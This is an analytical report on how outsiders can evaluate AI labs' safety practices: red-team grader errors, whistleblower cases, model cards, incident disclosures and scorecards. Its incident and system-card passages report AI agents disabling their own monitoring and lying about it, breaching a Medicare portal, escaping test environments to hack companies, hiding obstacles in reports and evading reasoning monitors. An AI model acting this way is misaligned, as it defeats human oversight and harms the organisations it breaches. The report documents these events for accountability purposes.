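Two systems that both fail half the time can get different measured failure rates, even if the grader is right 80% of the time on each. If the grader catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%, which makes the second system look considerably more dangerous. Testers can correct for this by having people check a sample of the grades for each system to estimate the grader's catch rate and false-flag rate. For the second system,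 the corrected rate is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

That correction assumes that people agree on the right grade, but they often disagree about toxic language and similar harms. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies choose AI graders in such cases. The usual practice is to make each human rater pick one answer, combine the picks into a single "correct" label, and choose the AI grader that matches the labels most often. A rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable must still pick one, and people and AI models may choose differently. In a test of five commercial models that rated toxicity, the usual practice selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for this ambiguity. The simplest remedy is to let raters mark every answer they consider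 reasonable.

These problems affect how much a reader can learn from the companies' own figures. OpenAI's published refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same set of cyber jailbreak tests, so comparing them is fairly informative, provided the grader was equally accurate on both models and OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on very similar requests. Astra's 91.5% is not comparable with a refusal rate from Google or Microsoft. To compare any two rates, a reader needs the definition of success, the requests, the number of tries per request and the grader's error rates on each system.

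### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues made the best-known criticism of red-teaming. They accepted that it can be valuable, and in all six of their cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But they objected to companies and governments offering it as an answer to every worry about AI safety, which they thought came close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

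They had several reasons for this. The exercises shared no common definition of red-teaming, and many began with a goal as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Only half of the reports gave examples of what the testers found, and none gave the full cost. Readers often couldn't tell whether the company had fixed the problems. All six exercises found risky behaviour, but none led the company to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that conflicting interests would make internal teams unlikely to recommend blocking a release, and that outsiders who might recommend it had no power to enforce it.

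The last finding is weaker than it sounds because the cases came from a search for public reports, and a company that abandons a model after a bad test has little reason to publish the results. Six cases are also too few to show how the industry behaves. The complaints about vague goals and missing details are much harder to dismiss because they concern what the public can check.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since answered part of the criticism. Both have published accounts of their methods, which supply much of the procedure above. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, adds a safeguard and tests again, and that automated red-teaming continues after release. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and then ran new automated attacks, as a proper re-test requires. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour,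 although public accounts don't make clear whether red-teaming exposed the problem.

Common standards are further off. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced joint work with the US government in May 2026 on shared datasets and more reproducible adversarial tests. This is the right kind of response to the complaint about structure, but at the time it was a research plan.

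Disclosure has improved least. Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for any red-team exercise, including which version the testers had, which harms they left out, what the exercise cost and who is responsible for each repair. A company could answer most of them in two pages without revealing any dangerous prompts. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft instead publish totals that don't show how many serious faults the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

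## Judging whether staff can raise concerns

Employees know much of what the companies leave out of their red-team totals. They may see a manager turn down a request for more testing, a two-week test cut to three days, or an executive overrule a reviewer. Model cards don't record these events, and an outside assessor would rarely know to ask about them unless an employee mentioned them.

An employee may know more about an incident at an AI company than a government can learn with its legal powers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, an engineer who worked on the incidents probably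 knows more about them than the state's lawyers did when they sued.

### Disputes at Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team and helped write the internal audit method that Raji and colleagues published in 2020. Late that year, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru set conditions for doing so and wrote that she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, while Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. The paper came out in March 2021, so outsiders can judge that criticism, but they can't see Google's internal reviews.

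Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true. An assessor would need to know how Google treated other employees who moved documents to judge whether it was punishing her for dissent.

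In March 2023, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in 2022. Microsoft replied that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and had added responsible AI staff in its product teams. That reply is fair on staff numbers, but an office that writes rules does not necessarily do the work of specialists who sit with designers. It would be more useful to know who took over each of the team's tasks.

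Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, warned that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures. After raising the problem internally, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board in March 2024. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels", according to Fortune (2024). CNBC reported within days that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had used. Jones's claim was unusually easy to check because anyone with the product could try those prompts. Outsiders can't test most internal warnings this way, because they concern unreleased models or private decisions.

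### OpenAI's exit agreements and safety teams

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an online estimate that these terms bound more than 500 former employees. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language after Vox exposed the practice. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat alone could keep people quiet, so former employees' silence before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

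That July, insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before they spoke to regulators. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October, the first major AI company to do so, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

OpenAI also lost many of its safety staff in 2024. In May it closed its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and the team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for their safety concerns.

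In July OpenAI moved its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a job focused on AI reasoning. It said he would still do core safety work, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left in October to work "with fewer constraints", in the words of Fortune (2024).

Leike's complaint is the most useful of these to an assessor, because OpenAI's records should show how much computing power the team received. Brundage's reason could be a criticism of OpenAI or just a preference for independent work.

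### The dismissals of autumn 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety case programme. A week later they published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies.

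The safety researchers OpenAI fired had each heard different reasons. Korbak posted that OpenAI had told him he was fired because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property.

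Wang's case concerned an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. They say that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI first said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. It later told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. On 9 October, its research leaders wrote of a "significant breach of trust" beyond what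 the letter described, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that they would not discuss individual cases further.

OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak and colleagues say the company was writing its rules for the METR investigation as the work went on. To settle this disagreement, an assessor would need the written rule, the date it took effect and the messages that supposedly broke it, none of which appear in OpenAI's statements.

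Korbak's theory about the motive is harder to test. OpenAI's leaders publicly agreed that the industry must preserve its ability to monitor models, which counts slightly against his theory. But leaders can agree with a concern and still want to get rid of the person who keeps raising it.

The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about all three. If colleagues can't tell which conversations with METR led to Korbak's dismissal, their safest choice is to have fewer conversations.

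### What makes a reporting channel credible

A reporting channel should let employees bypass their line manager, who may have made the decision they are worried about. It should accept anonymous reports and set a deadline for an answer, since a reply after a launch is of little use. Employees also need a way to reach the board when the complaint concerns senior executives. The company must forbid retaliation and should state what staff may tell outside researchers. The table compares the three companies' published rules.

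| Feature | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route around the manager | Several channels in the Code of Conduct | Any manager, HR, Finance, the legal department or the Integrity Portal | Compliance team or Integrity Line |
| Anonymity | No AI-specific rule published | Yes, where national law permits | Yes, through the Integrity Line |
| Deadline for an answer | Described in a survey, but no public AI policy | None stated | Misconduct: update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. AI safety: none stated |
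| Access to the board | No AI-specific route published | No direct route stated | Compliance may pass a concern to the Safety and Security Committee |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden, including for refusing to break a policy | Forbidden, including subtle forms such as isolating someone |
| Talking to outside researchers | No AI-specific rule published | None stated | Protection covers reports to public authorities |

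OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed of the three, but it treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Suppose a tester sees a manager cut short a biological weapons evaluation. If the manager intentionally broke a company policy, the tester can report misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigates credible allegations and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the manager broke no rule but the test was too short to give reliable results, the tester has an AI safety concern. The Compliance team reviews that with experts and tells the tester when it has finished, but OpenAI sets no deadline and does not consider the review a formal investigation. The second situation is probably more common, because the frameworks leave much to judgement.

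The policy also doesn't help someone in Korbak's position. OpenAI protects good-faith reports to regulators, the police, Congress and other public bodies, but METR is not a public body, and OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. An employee whose job includes talking to METR therefore depends on what a manager has authorised, and should get that in writing. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would fill this gap.

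AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version of OpenAI's policy at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But staff still had no stated right of appeal and no direct path to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI also warns that a promise not to retaliate may not be legally enforceable, since American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at will.

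Microsoft added a channel for technology concerns after the dispute over the Israeli military's use of Azure. In a November 2025 memo published by GeekWire, Brad Smith told employees that they could use a new "Trusted Technology Review" section of the Integrity Portal, anonymously if they wished. The channel is for practices that may violate Microsoft's policies on developing and deploying technology, so it may not suit someone who thinks a policy itself is too weak. The February 2026 version of Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework is broader, because it invites concerns about the framework as well as its implementation. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report says the company has updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to address AI concerns. An assessor should ask for the old and new texts.

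An especially good provision in Microsoft's *Speaking up* prohibits retaliation against employees who refuse to break the law or company policy, even if their refusal loses business. That could protect an engineer who won't ship a product without a required review.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Google's Code of Conduct applied instead. In July 2025, the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored Google DeepMind 1.54 and OpenAI 3.56, compared with 8.35 for ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems. Google's practices may be better than its score, since companies that publish little receive low scores. OpenAI's score predates its 2026 policy.

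A good written policy also doesn't prove that the reporting channel works. In November 2025, every company in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored zero for tracking the outcomes of reports and for outside certification of its system. An internal auditor could start with last year's reports and count how many led to a change, how long staff waited for a response and how many of the staff known to have made reports still work there.

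### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees of frontier AI developers rights that don't depend on company policy. The rights cover staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These employees can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. As in OpenAI's 2026 framework, the bar for a catastrophic risk is high: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

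They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague covered by the Act who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause for their belief, not proof. The company may not retaliate or use a contract, including an exit agreement, to prevent the report.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send the person who raised a concern monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. AIWI could not find either commitment in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may do both in practice.

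The Act would not have helped everyone discussed above. Jones worried about violent and sexualised images, and Gebru's paper dealt with problems such as bias. Both concerns fall far short of the Act's catastrophic threshold. A product engineer who comes across a serious danger may not count as safety staff. Contractors fall outside the definition, and employees in Washington State or London may be unable to rely on Californian employment law. The Act also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to research groups such as METR.

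Other laws fill only some of these gaps. A general California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous decision about AI may be legal. AIWI points out that the federal Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company and not to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not passed when AIWI wrote in January 2026.

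SB 53's whistleblower protections probably cover the kind of job the three OpenAI researchers held. Korbak's conversations with METR would not qualify as protected reports, but his internal warnings about monitoring might, if they described a specific and substantial danger. He would have to show that the warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence, much more than a statement on X, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons.

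### What a departure can prove

Outsiders can learn very little from a dismissal until they know the reasons for it. When news of OpenAI's dismissals broke, the congressman Greg Casar said it looked "like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers had not yet published their account, and OpenAI had not identified the information involved. Casar's suspicion was reasonable, but the evidence then fitted a real security breach equally well.

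A claim that a company fired an employee in retaliation would be stronger if the employee raised the concern before the company began to investigate them, and if colleagues who broke the same rule kept their jobs. Reasons written down at the time of the dismissal are better evidence than reasons the company gives after a public outcry.

A resignation is good evidence of what the person believed, particularly if leaving was expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo's sincerity is hard to doubt because he gave up equity to be able to criticise OpenAI. But sincere people can misjudge a risk, and someone on one team may not know what another team has done about it. Leike's account of a shortage of computing power is better evidence about OpenAI's safety work than his general loss of confidence in its leaders, because it describes something the company did or failed to do.

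Statistics on retaliation can also mislead. AIWI cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. But comparing the risks also requires the number of people who used each route. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally, for example, a 90% share of the cases would mean they face a lower risk than the rest.

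A dismissal also cannot show whether a particular model is safe. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, some staff could evidently influence a release at the time.

Even when employees can speak freely, their objections may not change anything. A former Google DeepMind employee who opposed the company's classified Pentagon contract wrote in Transformer that the deal included "zero binding concessions" to the staff who had objected. If a company says it welcomes dissent, an assessor should ask for an example of a decision that changed because of it, and for the document that shows the change.

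## Checking the companies' published claims

Most outsiders never hear from an employee and must rely on what a company publishes, usually a system card or model card. A card shows what the company claims and, at best, how it tested the claim. But the company chose the tests, ran most of them and decided which results to publish. Readers can still learn a good deal by comparing the card with the company's earlier promises.

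### From a promise to a result

Checking goes faster if it starts with a promise specific enough that evidence could show the company broke it. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes "a comprehensive approach" to stress-testing, which no test result could contradict. The Frontier Safety Framework is more specific, because it commits Google DeepMind to assessing a new frontier model against the framework's capability levels before the first external deployment.

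The next step is to find the version of the company's framework that was in force when the model was released. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page dates all four versions of its framework: 17 May 2024, 4 February 2025, 22 September 2025 and 17 April 2026. A model released in October 2025 therefore has to meet the September version, 3.0. OpenAI announced its current thresholds on 15 April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI stated that this was the first card under version 2 of the framework, and that the Safety Advisory Group had found neither model at the High level in any category.

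Companies edit their cards after publishing them, so readers should save a copy. OpenAI keeps a dated log of changes to the GPT-6 Astra card. On 22 September 2026 it noted that it had updated some alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix, and a week later it added another appendix on its Dots agents. The current card therefore includes some evidence that OpenAI did not have at the launch on 3 September.

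The reader can then list each promised test and look for its result. Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, suggests checking whether an outsider can trace the reasoning from a measured behaviour to the safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, for example, calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". To use that claim, a reader has to find in the full card which scenarios OpenAI tested, how many there were and how often each model failed.

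A reader checking these claims can record when the company tested the model, when someone outside the company first used it, and when the results came out. If a promised test has no published result, "no public result" is a more accurate entry than "no test", because the company may have run the test without publishing the result.

### Three recent models

The table applies these steps to one model from each company.

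| | Google: Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Microsoft: MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside use | 30 September 2026 | November 2026 | March 2026 |
| Rules in force | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Apparently version 2 of the Preparedness Framework | Responsible AI Standard, whose current text is not public |
| Public record | Model card and a separate safety report | System card | Case study and training-data summary |
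| Promised check | Assessment against capability levels before outside use | Rating in three risk categories, with safeguards to match | Unknown without the text |
| Reported outcome | Google could not rule out that the model was approaching three levels | Critical for cyber; High for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | Risk rated "low" |
| Still to settle | Whether the assessment came before partners had access | What standard the safeguards for a Critical model had to meet | Failure counts, and the threshold for "low" |

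Argon has by far the longest documentation of the three. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, counts 14 pages in the model card and 217 in the safety report. Readers can quickly match promises to tests using the contents list of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which shows an assessment for each area the framework covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a group of risks that includes automated AI research and loss of control. Google also lists independent outside testing for each of the three kinds of misuse.

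The main finding, as quoted by thezvi, is that Google "cannot rule out" that Argon without safeguards was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information, and the lower tracked level for evading human oversight. The framework requires a safety case when a model has "reached" a critical level, so this finding does not clearly trigger the requirement. The report's chapters on misuse have headings for safeguards and resistance to attack, but none for a safety case. Google may have made the safety case under another heading or kept it internal, since the framework requires a governance body to review it but does not require Google to publish it. An assessor should ask whether Google treated the levels as reached.

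Google began giving Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners on 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives 13 October as the date it published or last updated Argon's card. The framework allows this order because it requires an assessment before outside use, but not publication. Google can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body accepts the residual risk. But a Google executive quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* said that trusted defenders would get Argon without its cyber guardrails. Releasing the model this way to a small group is low-risk only if the members are careful and their own systems are secure. If Google relied on the exemption, it should explain how it checked both.

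Long reports can also mislead through their choice of comparisons. thezvi found that Google compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy. Readers can catch this by noting which model each score is compared with.

Google publishes much less about its smaller models. It based its frontier safety finding for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) on tests of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, because it judged that the new one had no meaningful new capabilities in the areas its framework covers. The framework allows this. For much else, including known limitations, the 3.8 model card refers readers to the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which refers them to the card for 3.6.

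Google also reports that 3.8 Flash "regressed slightly" on safety in languages other than English, by 5.4 percentage points. It doesn't publish the starting rate, which determines how large the relative increase was. If the failure rate was 20% before, failures rose by about a quarter, but if it was 1%, they became more than six times as common. Google says its reviewers found that nearly all of the flagged cases were false alarms or not egregious.

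The launch announcement for GPT-6.2 Astra is no substitute for its system card. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens by describing better slides and spreadsheets, cleaner code and lower costs. In the card, OpenAI rates the model, which is the first it has released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement, in every category of the Preparedness Framework. In the passage with the ratings, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI writes only that "we determined" them, whereas in the o3 card it named the Safety Advisory Group.

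OpenAI also reports several unfavourable results. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. After finding that the model had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI changed when it refuses high-risk requests, which thezvi considers only a partial fix. These admissions make the card more believable, though the signs of test recognition make its good results less convincing.

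Outsiders can do little to check Microsoft's claims about MAI-Image-2. Microsoft's February 2026 frontier framework covers threats to national security and large-scale public safety. Microsoft leaves other risks, which would include most of those from an image generator, to its broader governance rules, mainly the Responsible AI Standard. Outsiders can't check the model against that standard because they can't read it. The newer card for *MAI-Image-2.6*, dated 4 September 2026, doesn't help because its results are for a different model.

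Microsoft did better on the training-data summary, which it dated 19 March 2026, the same day as the model. In July, AI Accountability Lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gave the document itself 85 out of 100 for transparency, but gave its general information only 46 for clarity. These scores measure how well Microsoft described its data, not how often the model produces harmful pictures.

Microsoft's reasoning model from June 2026, MAI-thinking-1, is closer to what the frontier framework was written for. The framework commits Microsoft to modeling the risks of each tracked capability and using the results to guide its red-teaming and evaluations. The *MAI-thinking-1 model card* opens with the advantages of buying through Azure, such as unified billing, but an assessor should look for a separate rating on each tracked capability. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, its launch post for seven MAI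 models, Microsoft says developers will be able to tune a model's weights. Test results for the original model may not hold for a version that a customer has altered.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known case of a missing model card is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became available to the public on 25 March 2025. Google's White House and Seoul commitments seemed to require a published safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming", but Google had still not published one a week later.

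Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, called its information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". In the card, Google promised a technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed on 17 June, twelve weeks after the public first had access to the model.

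Google's denial is defensible only if the promises did not cover a model labelled as a preview or an experiment. The label makes little difference to the risk, because anyone could use the model before general availability. Google also renamed the March model "Experimental (03-25)" in the card it updated in May, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, and used "Preview" for a newer version, so a reader could easily attribute the results to the wrong model.

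Google's safety reporting has improved for its flagship models. Google dated the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) 18 November 2025, the day it released the model, and wrote that the card gave more essential information than earlier ones. It published a separate report on severe risks the same month. Argon's documentation is far longer than the six pages published in April 2025, but the first outside users again got the model before its safety report came out.

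OpenAI has also become more open about timing. It gave its August 2026 warning about Astra almost four weeks before it released the model. On 1 September it promised to include more details of its testing in the system card at launch, and it kept that promise two days later when it published the card with the model.

### Incident reports

Readers can check a system card, which describes what a company expected before release, against incident reports, which describe what went wrong. This works only if the company notices the incident and somebody makes it public. Readers need to know when the incident happened, when the company found out, when it told the people affected and what prompted it to disclose the incident.

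OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it added two recent cases, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might only have been too persistent, but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. This is unusually frank for a company, but OpenAI chose which cases to include, and outsiders don't know how many it left out.

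In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

To judge that delay, an assessor needs to know the date on which OpenAI itself discovered the breach. If it found out in September, its monitoring missed an intrusion into a government system for about three months. If it found out in June, its monitoring worked, but the company waited all summer to tell the government. These failures need different fixes. Legal reporting deadlines also often run from the date of discovery.

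Google described its agents' mistakes in more general terms. In June 2026 it said it had analysed a million coding-agent tasks and used the findings to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, one of its agents, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). Google said most of the flagged incidents came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. It's hard to know how reassuring this is without a count. Even one incident in every 10,000 tasks would make 100 incidents, and some of those could have had other causes.

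In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. Google confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Most people therefore learned of it from a newspaper rather than a Google safety report. If the break-ins took place before June and Google already knew about them, its June summary left out its most serious incidents.

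None of these reports concerns Microsoft's own models. Its agents could have caused fewer incidents, or it could run fewer risky tests or have disclosed less. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor way to rank the companies, and it would reward a company that disclosed nothing. It is more useful to compare the delays and how often each company's own monitoring found the problem before a victim or a journalist did. Outsiders can now also check Google and OpenAI against a voluntary White House accord that both signed in September 2026, in which, Hindustan Times reports, companies pledged stronger internal controls, monitoring and detection.

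### How scorecards are built

Scorecards make the same kind of comparison for many companies at once. Researchers choose a list of items, collect evidence on each, score each item by a written rule or expert judgement, and combine the scores.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses well enough. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* goes through Google's answers one by one. Google got the point on web crawling, for instance, because it names its crawlers and explains how website owners can opt out. A company that collected data much more aggressively could earn the same point, because the index scores disclosure.

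In the December 2025 edition, Google scored 41, down from 47 in 2024, and OpenAI scored 35, down from 49. The 2025 average was about 40. The researchers had added new items, on subjects such as how companies acquire data, so the lower scores don't simply mean that the companies became more secretive. The 2025 edition did not include Microsoft, which had scored 62 in 2024.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgement. The institute gathers evidence on several dozen indicators, and a panel of experts uses it to grade companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. For one indicator, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the institute rated the detail of reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro and high for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, and found that DeepSeek had reported nothing for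 R1. It would also have found nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April, when the model was already in use but its model card had not been published. In December 2025 the overall grades were C+ for OpenAI and C for Google DeepMind. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. The institute did not grade Microsoft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scores 16 companies on what they had disclosed, using a detailed guide based on the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies got zero.

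Other researchers grade the text of the frontier safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos (2025) graded twelve frameworks, including those of all three companies, against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, partly because almost no company sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. In July 2025 ratings by SaferAI, the non-profit behind this work, OpenAI got 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. Google's rating was for version 2.0 of its framework, which is no longer in force.

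### Why the order can change

The ranking in a scorecard depends partly on how much each area counts. Suppose company A scores 80 for its published tests and 20 for its incident reports, while company B scores 50 for both. If tests count for 70% of the total and incidents for 30%, A wins:

A: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62

B: 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 50 = 50

If the weights are 30% and 70% instead, A's total falls to 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38 while B's stays at 50, even though neither company has changed anything it does. With equal weights, they tie at 50.

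No choice of weights is neutral. Even if an index gives one point per item, an area with 30 items counts three times as much as an area with ten. Before quoting a ranking, a reader should recalculate it with other reasonable weights. If the order changes, the ranking reflects the priorities of the people who built the index more than it shows which company is better, and the scores for each area are more useful than the total.

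### What the companies object to

All these methods score what companies disclose or write in their policies. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights may have excellent security that they don't describe in public. A company can also earn points for a detailed account of a poor test.

Google DeepMind made a version of this objection in July 2025, when it told the Guardian that the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. That is certainly true, as it would be of any outside score. But only Google can supply the missing evidence, and its objection is no reason to assume that evidence would be favourable.

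Companies also have reasons to hold some things back. Google DeepMind's framework makes even its disclosures to governments subject to confidentiality and to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information". thezvi wanted more detail on Argon's safeguards but accepted that Google keeps them vague to protect trade secrets. An exact description of a filter could also help somebody get past it. There is much less of that risk in publishing the number of tests, their dates, the failure rate before and after a repair, and the name of the body that approved the release, but companies often leave these details out.

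## Arranging access for outside assessors

A company with good reason not to publish how a filter works can still show it to an outsider who promises to keep the details secret. The outsider can then tell the public whether the company's claim about the filter is true. The value of that verdict depends largely on what the outsider was allowed to examine, which the company usually settles in a private contract before the work begins.

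### What each level of access can test

The usual names for the levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able to send inputs to a system and study its outputs, much as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and allows the assessor to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material outside the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

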